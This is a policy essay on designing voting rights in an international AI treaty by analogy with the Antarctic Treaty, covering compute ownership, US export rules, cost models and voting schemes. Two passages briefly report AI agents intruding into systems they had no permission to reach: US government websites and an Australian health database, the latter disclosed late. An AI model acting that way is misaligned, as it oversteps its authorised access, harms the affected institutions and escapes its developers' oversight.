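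National programmes do most Antarctic research, so it is usually clear which government deserves the credit, but private companies hold most of the capability in AI. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had more than twice China's share.

State-backed projects do little to change this. Projects supported by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI.

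A treaty would therefore need a rule for crediting companies to states. It could credit the state where a company has its headquarters, because that government can usually license the company, tax it and order it to stop. Schwab and colleagues write that other states must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax". But a sale can change which state gets the credit. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a rule based on the ultimate owner would have credited DeepMind's work to the United States instead of Britain, although its researchers stayed in London.

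A treaty could instead credit the state where the chips are, since that government can inspect the building and cut off the electricity. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes, and the chips may be in another country. If a Chinese developer trained a model in Malaysia, in a data centre owned by a Singaporean company, Malaysia would get the credit under a location rule, Singapore under an ownership rule and China under a developer rule. Giving full credit to all three would count the same chips three times.

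Chinese companies will rent about one million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that data centres with 12 million H100-equivalents held about 27% of the world's deployed compute in July, which implies a total of about 44 million. The compute rented in 2026 would then be roughly 2% of the world's total, about a fifth as much as China has at home.

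Copying has no close Antarctic parallel either. A state can download a published AI model or steal a secret one, and then pass a capability test without having done the research. The leading models also change within months, while an Antarctic programme takes years to build.

### How American export rules could decide who qualifies

The United States barred exporters from sending advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence, so some of those companies legally rented Nvidia chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were mapping the practice by August, after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule, took effect on 19 November 2026.

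The new rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau measures "significant" by adding up the rated performance of the chips, with a limit of 12 million points at one data centre or a group of linked ones. An Nvidia H200 scores less than 21,000 points, so the limit allows at least 570 of them, a small fraction of the 30,000 or so chips in the example of a 10²⁶ run.

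A data centre that bought chips for another purpose also needs a licence to start using them for Chinese customers. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

The effect on China's vote would depend on the test. China would still have about 10% of the world's compute at home, so it would pass a 5% test based on location. But a Chinese developer that relied on rented chips might not complete its next large training run, and its models might fall further behind in evaluations. The United States could weaken another state's claim to a vote this way without any discussion at a treaty meeting.

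Third countries are more exposed because the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the US commerce secretary can add others. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so an American company could fill a data centre in São Paulo with chips while a Brazilian competitor waited for permission. Brazil might then pass a location test because of American companies' chips but fail a test based on what its own companies control. The rule also restores licence requirements for several existing groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE.

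In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export H200-class chips to China and began deciding case by case. A state could therefore pass a test for voting rights one year and fail it the next because US officials changed their export policy.

Nvidia can also restrict access. By November it had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

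A state that is refused the use of one country's Antarctic station can usually look for another host, but an applicant under an AI treaty that was refused advanced chips would have few other suppliers. Drafters could guarantee chips to any state trying to qualify, but the United States would be unlikely to agree. Counting safety work toward a vote would be simpler, because much of it needs far less compute.

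### Thresholds, renewal and judges

The drafters would have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that moves. A fixed number is clear, and a state can plan how to reach it, but growth in compute would soon make it too easy to reach. Somebody would have to update a moving threshold. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, updates its lists by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia has been accused of blocking those updates on its own.

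A treaty could avoid that by including a formula, such as one-tenth of the largest training run in the previous two years. The formula should use measured figures rather than a forecast. Emberson puts growth in the world's total compute at 3.3-fold a year, while *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the compute chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a treaty raised its threshold 3.3-fold a year and growth turned out to be 2.5-fold, the threshold would be more than twice as high as intended after three years.

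Periodic renewal would stop states from keeping votes they no longer qualify for, as Antarctic Treaty members can. AI changes fast enough to justify a review every year, but a state just above the line might then gain and lose its vote repeatedly, perhaps in the middle of a negotiation. One compromise would be to review every year but remove a state's vote only after it failed twice in a row. Some states would then keep a vote for a year or so too long, but that seems acceptable for the sake of stability.

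Founders' seats are harder to settle. China could fail several of the tests above, partly because of American export policy, so it would probably refuse to sign without a permanent seat. The United States might want one too, in case its lead disappeared. Permanent seats for those two and conditional seats for everyone else would repeat the Antarctic division between original signatories and later arrivals. The drafters could limit the unfairness by requiring the founders to publish the same evidence as applicants, even though the founders could not lose their seats.

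Someone would also have to judge the evidence. Existing members could do it by consensus, as in Antarctica, but then any one of them could block a qualified state. An independent body would be harder for a single government to control, provided it could collect its own evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A body that relied on governments' declarations could be similarly misled about compute.

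The members might refuse to let experts have the final word on who votes. A World Trade Organization rule for trade disputes could help. Under it, members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it. If an AI treaty had the same rule, a state that the experts found qualified would get its vote unless every member objected, including the applicant's allies. A single government could no longer keep such a state out, and any member could guarantee its admission by not objecting.

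## Would votes tied to AI capability be safe and accepted?

A treaty that gave votes to the states with the most advanced AI would be more likely to include the countries it cannot work without. But if a state could earn its vote by training frontier models, the treaty would reward the activity it was meant to restrain. It would also leave most of the world with no vote on a technology that can harm people everywhere, and many governments have already objected to having so little say over AI.

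### The case for letting the most capable states decide

An agreement on frontier AI fails if a state able to undermine it stays outside. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country, because otherwise only the cautious developers would stop. They expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead, some for security and access to AI infrastructure and others under the threat of sanctions.

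The American government has so far refused any universal arrangement. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that talks between governments about AI must not turn into "global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. A veto may be the least the United States would accept, as it was for the claimant states in 1959.

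This argument supports giving votes to the United States and China, which the agreement could do by naming them. A capability test becomes useful if more states become able to break the agreement, which could happen as training gets cheaper and more of them can build dangerous models. The test would give each of these states a vote, and so a reason to stay in, without a new negotiation each time.

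Small groups also tend to decide faster. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a paper on the international AI summits, warns that universal membership could dilute their focus and make agreement harder. Speed matters for AI because compute limits go out of date quickly. But a small group can still deadlock if its members have vetoes. The United States and Russia oversaw New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, through a joint commission that decided by consensus. Russia stopped attending the commission's sessions after October 2021 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

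The last argument for a capability condition is that the states running the systems know most about them. This was fairly true in Antarctica, where governments run the stations. Most of the knowledge about frontier AI is inside companies, and even they miss things. In mid-2026 OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice, and researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a commentary on American self-regulation. The US government gained no special insight in this case from being home to the developer. Outside evaluators also have expertise, which is a good reason to listen to them wherever they work.

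### What a capability test would encourage

The activity test works as an incentive in Antarctica because the parties want more science there. Some governments have built stations mainly to get a vote, which has overcrowded the South Shetland Islands, but this does not endanger people elsewhere.

A frontier model built to get a vote would be another powerful system that somebody could steal, misuse or lose control of. Building it would also create another developer with staff, investors and a reason to oppose limits. The more states built models to get votes, the harder it would be to achieve the treaty's aims.

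A capability test for votes could do harm even before the treaty came into force. If negotiators signalled that a training run above some threshold would earn a vote, governments would have a reason to finish one before the signing. An AI treaty could avoid this by setting the cutoff at a past date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but that would amount to a fixed list of founders that no later state could join.

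Every voting state would have an AI industry to protect, so the voters might agree only to weak limits. They might also agree to limits that hold, because they would be the ones with something to give up. The Antarctic Consultative Parties showed both tendencies when they negotiated rules for mining and then banned it.

Many governments already want their own frontier models, so a vote would only add to the existing pressure to build them. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic, an American AI company, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege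 that the producing state can withdraw within days. A memo published by Uppsala University (2026) urges mid-sized economies to pool their compute, energy, talent and data and develop competitive frontier models together.

### What a seat is worth

Whether the extra incentive matters depends on what a vote is worth and what qualifying costs. A government should try to qualify if

*pV* + *B* > *C*

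where *V* is the value of the vote, *p* is the chance that the existing members accept the state, *B* is whatever else the state gains from the qualifying activity, and *C* is the cost.

Suppose a middle power would pay $500 million a year for a vote on compute limits and access to chips. Over five years, the vote is worth $2.5 billion to it. For a simple first comparison, assume that the members are certain to accept the country (*p* = 1) and that it gains nothing besides the vote (*B* = 0).

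The treaty might ask for any of four things:

- **One training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.** Renting the chips costs about $140 million, on the assumptions used earlier for that threshold.
- **A run every year as large as the world's largest.** Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in frontier costs at between two and three and a half times a year. Belfield cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about $1 billion for models trained in 2024. Starting lower, at $500 million, and growing 2.5-fold a year, five runs would cost $32.2 billion.
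- **A run every year one-tenth as large.** This would cost about $3.2 billion.
- **Help with verification.** A team of 200 inspectors and engineers at $300,000 each, plus $40 million a year for laboratories, would cost $100 million a year, or $500 million in all. These staffing and laboratory figures are guesses.

| What the treaty asks for | Cost over five years | Gain or loss after counting the vote |
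|---|---|---|
| One run above 10²⁶ FLOP | $0.14 billion | Gain of $2.4 billion |
| A run every year matching the world's largest | $32.2 billion | Loss of $29.7 billion |
| A run every year one-tenth as large | $3.2 billion | Loss of $0.7 billion |
| Inspectors and laboratories | $0.5 billion | Gain of $2.0 billion |

The fixed threshold is the most dangerous design because it is so cheap to meet. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that either country could train a usable model for $8 million to $14 million on H100 chips. The treaty would give such a government a reason to spend at least ten times as much on a model it did not need. The training run would also use 100 times the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training.

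A state would not find it worthwhile to match the world's largest run just to get a vote. Even if costs only doubled each year, the five runs would cost $15.5 billion. At the faster rate, a vote would have to be worth more than $6 billion a year to cover their cost. This design would therefore do little to encourage states to build frontier AI, but hardly any would qualify to vote.

Under the one-tenth rule, the vote would be worth most of the cost, so a state would go ahead if it expected more than $0.7 billion in other benefits, such as sales or military uses. Such a state probably already has an AI industry, and the vote could persuade it to build at the frontier. If ten countries shared the full $32.2 billion cost of a joint project and the treaty credited the models to all of them, each would again pay $3.2 billion, and one project would produce ten votes.

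Verification pays for itself at these prices, and it produces more inspectors instead of more frontier models. But a government that could choose either route would still prefer a single training run because it is cheaper. Adding a safety route to a treaty with a low fixed threshold would therefore not stop states from building frontier models. The drafters would have to remove the training run from the test altogether.

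Uncertainty about admission also discourages the safety route more. Hiring the inspectors is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 20%, while the single run is worthwhile above 6%. A government that had watched Canada's Antarctic application fail year after year might reasonably decide not to hire the inspectors.

### Who bears the risk

Leaving other states out of decisions was easier to defend in 1959 because nobody lived permanently in Antarctica and few people outside the twelve countries would have noticed what the Consultative Parties decided. That defence has weakened as scientists have learned more about the ice sheets and sea level, and it would be weaker still for votes on AI.

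The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, but their risks "land globally", as Schwab and colleagues put it. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into a government health database in Australia. By Görgen's account, the intrusion happened in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. Australia has a permanent vote on Antarctica, but it would have no vote under an AI treaty that gave votes only to countries with a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

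AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects what some governments said. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI would affect every state and needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention. Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but said, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

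Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), objected to receiving standards that developing countries had too little part in writing, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Malaysia made a similar complaint about the Antarctic Treaty in 1983. The DRC's prime minister and South Africa's foreign minister also connected AI to Africa's critical minerals. That is partly a claim to a say based on capability, much like Belgium's case for giving uranium producers seats at the IAEA.

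Emrys Schoemaker of the United Nations University says in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026) that standards carry the assumptions of whoever writes them, while everyone else bears the cost of adapting. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that developing countries often carry heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance.

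The governments asking for a voice do not all want the same rules, however. Nigeria told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance, and India defended each country's right to develop its own models. A wider vote might work against people who want strict limits on frontier AI, though they sometimes assume it would favour them.

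### Would a universal body bind anyone?

The usual reply to these complaints is that a body open to everyone might have no effect on the states that matter. In November 2026, for example, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so more states declined to support it than voted for it (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

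Two months earlier, 22 leaders had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They included the leaders of Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would bring states together for a meeting but, unlike the activity test, would not decide which of them had a vote.

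China is not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The American position is the main obstacle. Schwab and colleagues report policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

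But Leicht's argument also applies to small bodies. A government that will not let the UN limit its companies may not let a council of two do it either. The evidence for small groups is a little better, because the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026. That is a good reason to begin with those two, but it does not show whether they should keep deciding alone.

Excluded states could also do more damage to an AI treaty than to the Antarctic Treaty. Few countries can reach Antarctica without help, but many can host a data centre, and Chinese companies already rent chips abroad. Inspectors would need permission from the host governments. States without a vote could also turn to another organisation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes one, backed by China, that aims for universal membership and puts sovereignty and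 development first.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments at a November summit in Barbados to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Regional pools of AI chips, also proposed at the summit, could help poorer states do the testing that a treaty might reward.

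### A safety condition

A treaty could tie votes to how a state controls AI instead of how much it has, so that no state could gain a vote by building a bigger model. The treaty might give a vote to any state that makes its developers test frontier models before release, lets independent evaluators examine them, reports serious incidents and admits inspectors.

At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron suggested something similar for trade, making market access conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Market access is probably a stronger incentive for companies than a vote would be for governments, and the two could work together.

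The condition is easiest to meet for states that have no AI companies to control. They could pass the necessary law quickly, so the treaty might end up with over a hundred voters and would need a way for them to make decisions. Many might still be slow to qualify, since only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty middle-power jurisdictions were in binding law.

The United States would probably fail a strict safety condition at first. In September 2026 the heads of its largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House under which auditors would report to each company's own board and no public authority would receive the reports. The condition could therefore exclude the country whose membership matters most. Exempting the United States and China, as the Antarctic founders exempted themselves from the activity test, would solve that, but developers in those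 two states pose most of the risk.

A safety condition is more useful if a state that breaks it can lose its vote. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. The Antarctic Treaty's voting members can't suspend one another's votes in this way, because each has a veto.

### Reserved seats

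Reserving some seats for states without frontier AI, as the IAEA does for states without advanced nuclear technology, would give them a say while keeping the leading powers involved. It would also make building frontier AI less attractive, because a middle power could hope to win an elected seat instead.

It is difficult to set the number of votes a decision should need. In a council of 15, with five seats for the most capable states and ten for elected ones, a ten-vote threshold would let the elected members impose a rule on all five AI powers. With an eleven-vote threshold, at least one AI power would have to agree, but that might be neither the United States nor China. Requiring the consent of both would bring back the veto, and the elected members could then stop a bad decision but could not pass a good one that either country opposed.

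Only ten elected states would sit on the council at a time, so most governments would wait years for a turn. Governments would also have to agree on the regional groups that choose the elected states. At the IAEA, the need for such agreement kept Kazakhstan waiting for more than three decades.

### Double majorities

Under a double majority, a proposal passes only if it wins a majority of the capable states and a majority of all the parties, so neither the AI powers nor the other states could impose rules on the other group. Abstentions would make the second requirement hard to meet. The Russian draft in November had more votes for it than against, but it would have failed because its 79 supporters were fewer than half of the 183 states that voted or abstained.

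The rule has less effect than it appears to when there are very few capable states. If the group contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each keeps its veto. With a third member, any two could outvote the other, and the United States would want to know who that member would be before signing.

Double majorities also make inaction more likely, since either group can stop a proposal. That is a serious drawback in a treaty meant to restrain AI. A majority of governments that share the views of Nigeria's and Argentina's could block a tighter compute limit that the United States and China had both accepted.

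### Decisions without a single-state veto

Ending the veto would most directly address the problems the Antarctic Treaty has had over new members and the emperor penguin. But a powerful government might refuse to join, or leave once it lost a vote. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes to discourage withdrawals by assessing countries' participation and linking the results to their reputations. This seems unlikely to deter a US administration whose president has called fears about AI a "hoax".

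A compromise would let a large majority update technical matters, such as test methods and compute limits, and keep consensus for changes to the treaty itself. Separating the two would be hard because compute limits also determine which models companies may train. A government that insisted on a veto would insist on one over compute limits. Letting an outvoted state opt out would keep it in the treaty, but a limit would achieve little if the United States or China could opt out.

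Removing the veto would also make each vote less valuable. Suppose the middle power's vote fell in value from $500 million a year to $100 million, making it worth $0.5 billion over five years. The government would then only break even if it earned the vote with a team of inspectors, but it would still come out $0.36 billion ahead if it earned the vote with a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the treaty still let such a run qualify, ending the veto would discourage the useful work of inspection before it discouraged the dangerous run.
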